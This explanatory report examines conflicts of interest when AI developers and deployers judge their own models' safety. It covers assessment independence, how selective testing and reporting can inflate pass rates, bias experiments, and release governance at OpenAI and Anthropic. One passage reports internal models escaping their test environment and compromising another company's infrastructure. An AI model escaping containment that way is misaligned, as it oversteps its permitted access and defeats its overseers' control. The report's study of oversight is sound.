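# When the organization deploying an AI also judges its safety

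## What does it mean for an organization to judge its own AI?

An AI safety assessment is an attempt to find out what harm an AI system could do and whether the risk is low enough to release or use it. Very often, the organization that wants to do so also makes the assessment. A model's developer, the organization that trains it, tests the model and decides when to offer it to customers. A deployer, an organization that puts the model to use, decides whether to let it advise patients or screen benefit claims. The deployer may be the developer or a separate body, such as a hospital or public agency.

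The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. They have written policies, known as safety frameworks, on which dangers they test for, what safeguards those dangers require and who decides. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, internal teams usually work in two stages. First, they test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it can, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

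*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says a company that judges its own AI has a structural conflict of interest, because it must decide when the system is too risky to release while trying to move fast and hold its place in the market. A public agency has no market share to protect, but it may be under pressure to launch because its budget already counts on the savings or a minister has announced the date. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, describing the standard practice in a keynote: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

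### Five decisions

A verdict of "safe enough" combines five decisions: which tests to run, how hard to look for problems, how much risk to accept, what to report, and whether to release the system. A hypothetical release shows how much each decision matters.

Suppose a company, Alder, has trained a model and wants to release it. Its safety team chooses a test of 50 hacking tasks, and under Alder's safety framework, any model that solves 10 or more needs extra safeguards. With one attempt at each task and ordinary tools, the model solves 6. With ten attempts, better tools and two more weeks of work, it solves 12. Whether the model passes therefore depends on how thoroughly the team tests it, and the team can get a pass without falsifying anything. Managers could also get a pass by raising the limit to 15. They could publish the score of 6 without saying that the model had only one attempt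 at each task. Even knowing that the model can solve 12, they could release it without the safeguards, arguing that a competitor's model hacks just as well. And because the team tested only hacking, nobody learns whether the model is good at blackmail, for example.

A state benefits agency then buys access to the model to flag housing claims that look fraudulent. It faces the same five decisions about a different harm, mainly cutting off benefits to people who did nothing wrong.

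| Decision | Alder, the developer | The benefits agency, the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | The safety team, from the dangers that the framework lists | The fraud unit that asked for the tool |
| How hard to look | The safety team's manager, in the weeks that the product schedule leaves | The project manager, with a sample of old claims and whatever Alder will disclose |
| Where to set the limit | Senior managers, when they write or amend the framework | Program and legal heads, who settle how many honest claimants the tool may wrongly flag |
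| What to report | The safety team drafts, and legal and communications staff edit | The project manager drafts, and the agency's leadership decides what to publish |
| Whether to go ahead | The chief executive | The head of the agency |

Everyone listed in the table works for the organization that wants the launch. Real companies divide these rights differently, and some involve a board committee or a trust.

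The agency is also at a disadvantage because it did not build the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier companies hold and protect most of the privileged information, while organizations across the economy deploy tools that others built. The agency can count wrongly flagged claims, but it cannot see how Alder trained the model or that the 6 came from a single attempt per task. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and the same reasoning applies to an agency.

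Published frameworks leave much of this open, including how thoroughly to investigate. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 percent for third-party replication of its evaluations. OpenAI explicitly commits to replication only as part of a deeper investigation, which its internal Safety Advisory Group can choose whether to request.

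### First-party and third-party assessment

The terms for who does the checking come from product certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary standard, classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the organization that provides the thing checks it. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. When Alder tests its own model, the assessment is first-party. When the benefits agency tests Alder's model before buying it, the agency is a second party. When the agency later judges its own fraud-screening program, it is a first party.

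Under the ISO/IEC standard, an outside consultant who acts for the organization and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. Writers on AI often use the terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026) and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) both use "second-party" for contractors and "third-party" for evaluators who have no such tie to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum uses "third-party" more loosely. It includes outside experts who design tests for a developer's internal use, which ISO/IEC might well class as first-party work. This loose usage is common enough that "third-party" now means only that the assessor belongs to another organization, and readers have to check the assessor's independence case by case.

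ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An Alder employee can be impartial and report the 12 honestly even though Alder controls their salary. An outside firm can be free of Alder's control and still soften its findings in the hope of winning next year's contract. Rules can create independence fairly directly. They are meant to produce impartiality, but how far they do so is an empirical question.

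Assessments also differ in purpose. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as the claim that Alder made ten attempts at each task, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. It is meant to assure others that the organization's information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

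### Why anyone uses in-house assessors

In-house assessors know the model better than outsiders do, have more access to it and can work faster. The people who built a model know what went into its training and where it has behaved oddly. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, and that few outside organizations can yet do the work rigorously and securely. The Forum represents developers, who have an interest in that conclusion, but critics of self-assessment accept much of the factual basis for it. Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a company's statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be more credible but often can't see enough to assess risk properly.

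One response is to have different people generate the facts and judge what they show overall. The forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* treats these as separate tasks that probably need different skills. It expects third parties to generate only a small part of the relevant facts during the period of greatest risk, with the company reporting the rest. An outside judge would then depend heavily on the company's evidence, so the judge's independence would not make up for a limited or biased set of tests.

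The gap in access is partly the developers' own choice. Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, an interface for sending queries to a model, which shows them little of how a company monitors and contains its systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and compromised another company's infrastructure. Even on site, they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, which would narrow the gap if the companies carry it through.

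It is harder to give outside evaluators the speed of an internal team. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An internal team can rerun a test the same afternoon, while an outside team generally has to negotiate a contract first.

### The three lines model

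Large organizations have an established way to get some independence while keeping inside knowledge. The three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), divides risk management among operating managers, specialist risk staff and internal audit.

In a factory that makes chilled soup, the kitchen managers are the first line. They make the soup, and keeping it safe is part of their job. The food safety department is the second line. It writes the temperature rules, watches the logs and challenges the kitchen when something looks wrong. Internal audit is the third line. Its staff check whether the thermometers work and whether the food safety department reads the logs, and they report to the board of directors. At Alder, the engineers who build and ship the model would be the first line and the safety team the second. An internal auditor would check whether the safety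 team ran the tests that the framework requires.

The board gives the third line its independence. Under the IIA model, the board oversees the hiring and firing of the chief audit executive, approves and resources the audit plan, and can hear from that executive without management present. Second-line staff may also report directly to the board, and the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions. Even so, the IIA regards second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. A laboratory's safety team also lacks full independence for this reason, however much its members care about safety.

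Internal audit, the third line, stays independent by staying out of management decisions, so it has no power to stop anything. An auditor can tell the board that the thermometers are broken, but only management or the board can halt soup production.

A new statement dated July 8, 2026, listed on the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, replaced the earlier paper. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new statement keeps the core structure. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) adds that independence from management does not mean complete isolation from it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that internal audit has some independence from product teams, but consider it insufficient on its own to give outsiders credible assurance about frontier AI.

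### Three separations

A structural separation keeps the safety evaluator from depending on the people who gain from deployment. An organization can make the evaluator's funding and selection, reporting line, or power to stop a release independent of those people, and can do any one of these without the others.

Separating funding and selection means that someone other than the assessed organization chooses and pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because an assessor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favorable finding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. No single company would then pay the assessor, but the industry as a whole still would, and the plan relies on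 the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund.

An assessor's reporting line leads to whoever decides their pay, promotion and dismissal. Alder could separate this line by having its safety team report to the board instead of the head of product. The benefits agency could have its assessors report to an inspector outside the fraud program.

A veto is the power to stop a release or use, not just to advise against it. Plans for outside assessment often don't give assessors one. Charnock and colleagues list the routes an assessor's serious concern might take: no formal route, a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body. In each case, someone other than the assessor decides whether to act.

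The three separations affect different decisions among the five. Independent money and an independent boss matter most for the choice of tests, the effort and the report, where a dependent assessor could be lenient. A veto affects the decision to go ahead. An assessor with a veto has no reason to use it if they see only Alder's figure of 6, and an independent assessor who finds the 12 may be unable to stop the release without a veto. If Alder's managers write the framework, they still control the limit of 10 even with all three separations in place.

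### What would show that a separation changes outcomes

Suppose Alder does move its safety team under the board, and the team reports twice as many problems the next year. Those findings will reduce harm only if they reach someone with the power to act, that person changes the release, and the change works.

Counts of reported problems are also ambiguous, because they may rise when the model gets worse or when the team becomes more candid. Assessors can become stricter without becoming more accurate, and hold back a useful system that would have hurt nobody. The most informative measure is therefore harm itself, such as payments wrongly stopped at the agency or break-ins that Alder's model made possible. The next best measure is a changed decision, like a delay or an added safeguard. A change in reports alone is weaker evidence, but still useful, because a manager cannot act on a danger that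 nobody has reported.

A study's method of comparison matters as much as what it measures, and the strongest design is the randomized experiment. If a government randomly assigned outside inspectors to 100 of 200 benefits offices, the two groups would be alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in wrongly stopped payments would be due to the inspectors.

Next is a natural experiment, in which a law or an accident assigns inspectors roughly as the lots would have. For instance, a law might require inspectors only in offices above a certain budget, so researchers can compare offices just above the cutoff with those just below it. The comparison fails if another rule starts at the same cutoff.

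Correlations are weaker evidence. Organizations that choose independent assessors may have fewer accidents simply because they are more careful. Case studies are the weakest evidence for this purpose. A case study can trace how a warning got lost between a safety team and a chief executive, and a single case is enough to refute the claim that a veto always works. But it cannot show what would have happened under another arrangement, and people tend to write case studies about disasters.

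This ranking is awkward for frontier AI because there are only a handful of laboratories, and the harms that worry people most are rare or have not happened. Researchers therefore can't run a randomized trial across hundreds of laboratories and count the catastrophes. Evidence from the stronger designs has to come from fields with many similar organizations and countable harms, and it is uncertain how well each result carries over to frontier AI. Financial auditors, for example, work to established standards, but Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. An assessor with no financial or management ties to the developer may therefore still have to decide what counts as a pass.

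## How does a conflict of interest bend a safety judgment?

An organization with a conflict of interest can bend a safety judgment, for example, by choosing convenient tests, making little effort to draw out a dangerous ability, relaxing the safety limit, or reporting only favorable results. Its staff may also read ambiguous evidence in its favor without noticing, or keep quiet about a problem because they fear for their jobs.

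Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer, gives each model a risk score and releases only models that score below 45. Its newest model has a true score of 50, so it should fail. But each test run has some random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of runs land within 10 points of the true score. The limit is half a standard deviation below the true score, so even if Alder tests the model only once and reports the result honestly, there is about a 31 percent chance that the model will wrongly pass.

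### Tests, effort and limits

A team that expects a bad result on a test has a reason to drop it or postpone it until after the release, and can usually defend the decision by citing cost or relevance.

A developer can also train its model for the tests it has chosen. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a language model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test set of similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The experiment measured answer quality rather than safety, but a company that trains on prompts resembling its safety tests could well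 raise its scores on those tests while making the model little safer elsewhere.

Weak effort is harder to spot, because a model that testers didn't test hard enough looks the same as one that lacks the dangerous ability. Suppose Alder's team uses poor tools that lower the model's scores by 10 points on average. The model now passes 69 percent of the time.

In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) analyze a deliberate version of this, in which a worker rewards a supervisor for not monitoring at all, rather than for monitoring and then lying about the result. A laboratory can get the same outcome without a deal, because a tight product schedule also limits how thoroughly its testers look for problems.

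Alder could instead keep the test the same and raise the limit from 45 to 55. The model would again pass 69 percent of the time. Outsiders have a better chance of catching this, since they can compare the old and new versions of a published framework but rarely see how hard a team tried. A company may have good reasons to raise a limit, for instance if it set the old one before anyone had much experience with the danger. But the timing matters, because managers who have already seen a score of 50 know which limits would allow the model to pass.

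### Selective reporting

Now suppose the team tests the model properly five times but reports only the lowest score. Each run has a 69 percent chance of correctly failing the model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five runs fail it is 0.69^5, or about 16 percent, so the model passes 84 percent of the time. If the team averaged the five scores instead, the model would pass only 13 percent of the time.

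| What Alder does | Chance that the model wrongly passes |
|---|---|
| Tests five times and reports the average | 13% |
| Tests once and reports the score | 31% |
| Tests once, with weak effort that lowers scores by 10 points | 69% |
| Tests once and raises the limit to 55 | 69% |
| Tests five times and reports the lowest score | 84% |
| Tests five times with weak effort and reports the lowest score | 99.7% |

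A team can end up with an 84 percent chance of reporting a pass without meaning to hide anything. Suppose the model fails the first run, and someone looks for a bug in the test setup, finds one and runs the test again. If the team does this after every failure, up to five runs in all, and stops at the first pass, its chance of reporting a pass is exactly the same as if it ran the test five times and reported the best result. The bugs may be real, but looking for them only after a failure biases the outcome toward a pass.

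Chatbot Arena provides a measured example, though it concerns rankings, not safety. Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release in 2025. They could not see how those versions had scored, so they submitted two identical copies of one model themselves. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

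The gap between the identical copies is within the leaderboard's margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score. A company that can submit several copies and keep the best score gets a higher rank from that error. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and so has an interest in the criticism, but the result for identical copies is hard to dismiss. The researchers recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap how many versions a company can test at once. For safety tests, the equivalent would be to log every run in a record that the team cannot edit later.

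Companies in other industries have withheld much more than a few bad runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product." In 1954, manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while privately funding research that strengthened the evidence linking tobacco to disease.

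The energy industry did something similar with climate change. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. A Stanford engineer later warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt." Six months after that warning, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks of burning more fossil fuel.

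In both industries the in-house researchers got the science largely right. The failure came afterwards, when companies decided what to tell the public, so better tests would not have helped much. The California report cautions that AI companies may have different motives. These are also case studies of failures, so they don't show how often companies suppress their findings.

### How honest people misjudge

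People's interests can affect their conclusions even when they aren't hiding anything. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same case file and predicted what a judge would award. On average, the plaintiffs predicted almost twice as much as the defendants. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the gap to people giving more weight to the facts that help their side.

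In a follow-up experiment, *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. They gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a $100,000 claim and rewarded them for guessing close to the judge's actual award of $30,560. In the control group, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and their average gap was $4,676. Of these pairs, 96 percent settled, compared with 65 percent of the control group.

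In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. If the result carries over to AI, general training about conflicts of interest will do little for a safety team, but requiring the team to write out the case against release might help. However, nobody in these experiments was judging an AI system, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have taken cues about what the experimenters wanted.

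In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied professional auditors, who, like safety assessors, are supposed to be impartial. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the role made no difference. The auditors also gave their own valuations, and the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how favorable these were.

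This is modest evidence on its own, but the experiment may understate what happens in practice because the auditors had no real client to defend their answers to.

The same paper reports two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, that show more clearly what people privately believe. In the first, participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them, and all read the same information. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

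The advisers knew that their role influenced their valuations but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The advisers were also overconfident. In the last experiment, 57 percent bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25 percent were right.

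Advisers on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on the sale price. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay. But the fixed-fee advisers skewed their private valuations even though they had nothing to gain from it, which suggests that working for one side is enough to bias people. At Alder, that would apply to a safety researcher who gets no launch bonus but has spent a year helping colleagues get the model ready. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for their theory of why professionals often don't realize how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

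### Silence and collusion

Some employees will see the problem and say nothing. An Alder engineer might suspect that a passing score of 43 came from a faulty run. If the engineer speaks up and is wrong, the launch is delayed for no reason and everyone knows who caused it. If the engineer is right, most of the benefit goes to strangers who will never hear about it. The engineer may also have a promotion or unvested shares at stake, and the dismissal of one outspoken colleague could be enough to keep the engineer quiet. Managers may then sincerely believe that nobody objects.

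An organization can also reward people for staying silent, often with something other than money. The standard economic treatment is Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper whose model appeared in its better-known form in 1986. In this three-level model, a principal, such as a company's owner, wants good work from an agent but cannot see how hard the agent tries. The principal hires a supervisor, who can see more and reports back.

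If the supervisor and the agent cannot make private deals, the solution is easy. The principal bases the agent's pay on the supervisor's report and pays the supervisor a flat salary, so the supervisor has no reason to lie.

In Tirole's example, the agent is a worker who makes parts, and the supervisor is an engineer who checks a sample for faults. The principal can see only that the parts have arrived. Once the engineer and the worker can exchange hidden favors, the flat salary no longer ensures honest reports. The worker loses money when the engineer reports faults, so both can gain if the engineer underreports them and the worker returns the favor. In this extreme case, the principal learns nothing from the engineer's reports, however much the engineer earns, and would do better not to hire one.

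In this model, both pay and penalties can backfire. Suppose a bad safety report would cost Alder's product division $10 million in lost sales. The division would give up almost $10 million to prevent the report, and it can offer the head of safety computing time, a bigger team or support for a promotion. To counter those favors with pay alone, the board would have to pay the head of safety more for honest reporting than the favors are worth to them. If the board doubles the division's penalty, the division has more reason to build a safe model, but it also has twice as much reason to persuade the head of safety to stay silent. If the board pays a bonus for bad news, it will get false alarms unless it can check the evidence.

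The principal does better if it can observe a result connected with quality, such as how often the parts break in use, because it can then tie the supervisor's pay to that result. For an AI model, that result would be harm after release, which works as a measure of common failures but comes too late for a catastrophe. Tirole also argues that long relationships make hidden deals easier to sustain, and that this helps explain why organizations hire consultants and why some governments regularly rotate their officials.

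The model describes what self-interested people would do if they could trade favors, but it can't be used to estimate how often they trade them. For evidence, Tirole draws on a sociologist's studies of two French organizations, where foremen usually sided with their workers and were very hard to get information from. Those foremen worked every day alongside the people they supervised, as an in-house safety team does.

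### When outside pressures are strong enough

Companies also face pressure to judge safety accurately. A company that releases a dangerous model can lose customers and face lawsuits, and many of its researchers care about doing the job properly. These pressures probably work quite well for frequent, visible failures. If Alder's model keeps giving customers wrong refunds, the customers will complain within days, and Alder will want to find the fault before they do.

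Liability works less well when the harm is rare and very large. Suppose a delay would cost Alder $100 million, and releasing the model now carries a 1 percent chance of doing $20 billion of damage. If Alder had to pay for all of it, the expected cost of release would be $200 million and Alder would wait. But if the whole company is worth $5 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $50 million and release looks cheaper than waiting. The same happens if Alder could pay in full but victims could prove the cause only a quarter of the time. Alder's own staff also have to estimate the chance of damage. If wishful thinking leads them to put it at 0.3 percent instead of 1 percent, they will calculate an expected cost of $60 million even with full liability.

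Delay weakens liability too. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the states required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer had emerged in the 1950s, so most of the executives who chose to stress doubt did not bear the cost of the settlement.

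Moore and colleagues doubt that tougher penalties can fix biased judgment. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the United States, but the threat of prison can only deter people who know they are doing something wrong. Punishment is also distant and uncertain, while the client's influence is immediate. This argument applies best to unconscious bias. Penalties should still deter someone from deliberately deleting a bad result if there is a fair chance of getting caught.

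Their first experiment is a useful test of whether professional norms and concern for reputation prevent bias. All the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias." They rejected the proposed accounts nearly three-quarters of the time, and fear for their reputations may well have contributed to that. Even so, the auditors who imagined working for the company were more lenient than the others.

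The cases in that experiment were deliberately ambiguous, and norms have more force where there is a clear rule to follow. Without agreed audit criteria for frontier AI, an Alder engineer who wants to act professionally has little guidance on how many times to run a test or which scores to report.

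## Who decides at the frontier laboratories?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees assess a new model's risks, and the chief executive makes or shares the final decision to release it. The companies differ mainly in who can stop the chief executive, and how.

Advisers can recommend a delay, but whoever has the power to decide can release the model anyway. The strength of a veto depends on what happens if the body that holds it does nothing. If Alder needs its board's approval, the launch waits until the board agrees, but if the board can only object, the launch goes ahead unless the board learns of a problem in time and objects.

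### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

The group has more influence over the standard a model must meet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, quotes OpenAI's rule that the group reviews and approves the company's threat models. These describe how a model could cause severe harm, and OpenAI uses them to set its capability limits. A model that reaches a "High" limit needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches a "Critical" limit also needs them during development. The chief executive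 still judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. It also signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Under the memorandum, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the committee can require changes to safety procedures.

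This power matters because managers can raise a threshold. A committee that could only enforce Alder's limit would have had to accept the change when Alder raised it from 45 to 55. OpenAI's committee can reject a model even if it is within the limit. Because OpenAI agreed to this power with a state official, the company can't remove it just by editing its framework.

But the committee has to act to stop a release, and it has to hear about the problem first. The internal group that assesses the model works for the company that wants to launch it.

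The committee is also not fully independent of the business, because many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

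OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. However, the foundation owns 26 percent of the business, so even a director who serves only the foundation has some reason to care about the company's value. If a long delay reduced that value by $100 billion, the foundation's stake would fall by $26 billion.

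OpenAI's history also gives some reason to doubt that a board's formal powers settle a dispute. In November 2023, the board fired Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the firing. The firing therefore did not test a safety veto, but a committee that halted an important release could face the same pressure from staff and investors.

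### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. The policy centers on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it has chosen to proceed.

Anthropic's internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They don't have to send the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of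 the board, until they have approved it.

The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. The officer can block a release if both must agree, but can only advise if the chief executive's view prevails. The policy also does not give the board or the trust a say in appointing or dismissing the officer or setting the officer's pay.

The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. Alder would be making this argument if it released its hacking model because a competitor's model hacks just as well. Under Anthropic's rule, Alder's managers could not approve that argument on their own, and the board could stop them just by not voting.

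The rule applies only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy. One of the two people whose decision would need approval therefore also judges whether it needs approval. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, considers the approval rule a substantive safeguard but asks who ensures that the company obtains the approvals before proceeding.

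Anthropic can also release a model before the next Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. The policy requires the officer to approve relevant deployment decisions, but it provides for approval by the board and trust only for Risk Reports, not for these separate analyses.

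Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would add little burden and make the company more accountable. They were commenting on the February 2026 version, which also dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.4 still does not require board approval for these deployments.

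The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, whose role here is only advisory. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, which strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. One in April gave the trust more power over outside review. In July, the company stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, citing sensitive information and its own growth. The July change matters because Anthropic relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

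### When Anthropic must hear an outsider

Anthropic's policy automatically requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

The bar for "highly capable" is very high. Anthropic has to conclude either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the rate of AI progress has about doubled, probably because AI is doing the research. The other condition, that a report is too heavily redacted, is easier to meet because the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make that judgment.

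The trust can also request a review when neither condition holds. It gained this power, and the right to approve the reviewers, on April 29, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic still picks the reviewers after consulting the board. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

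The test for commercial dependence is looser. The policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team that relies "entirely" on repeat work from Anthropic and its peers for its income, standing and success. A firm that earned 90 percent of its income from AI laboratories could arguably pass. The policy does not specify who pays for the review.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish criticism of the report or of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential information. But the chief executive and the officer have ordinarily approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider the report, though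 the reviewers' role would still be only advisory.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check could reveal that nobody asked the trust for a required approval, but it does not cover whether the company judged the risk correctly.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board

Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the other three are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

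Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees will depend on others for technical judgment, and that makes their power to call in outside reviewers more valuable.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Apart from the marginal-risk rule, the trust could stop a release only by persuading the directors or replacing them, which could easily take longer than the launch. The trust can also comment in public, as it does at the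 end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

The trust's appointees form a majority of the board only when all of its seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), describes the board as it stood on October 7, 2026. The trust had filled three of its four seats, and the fourth had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and a director elected by investors. The corporate charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote, so Dario Amodei could have decided a three-to-three split over a release.

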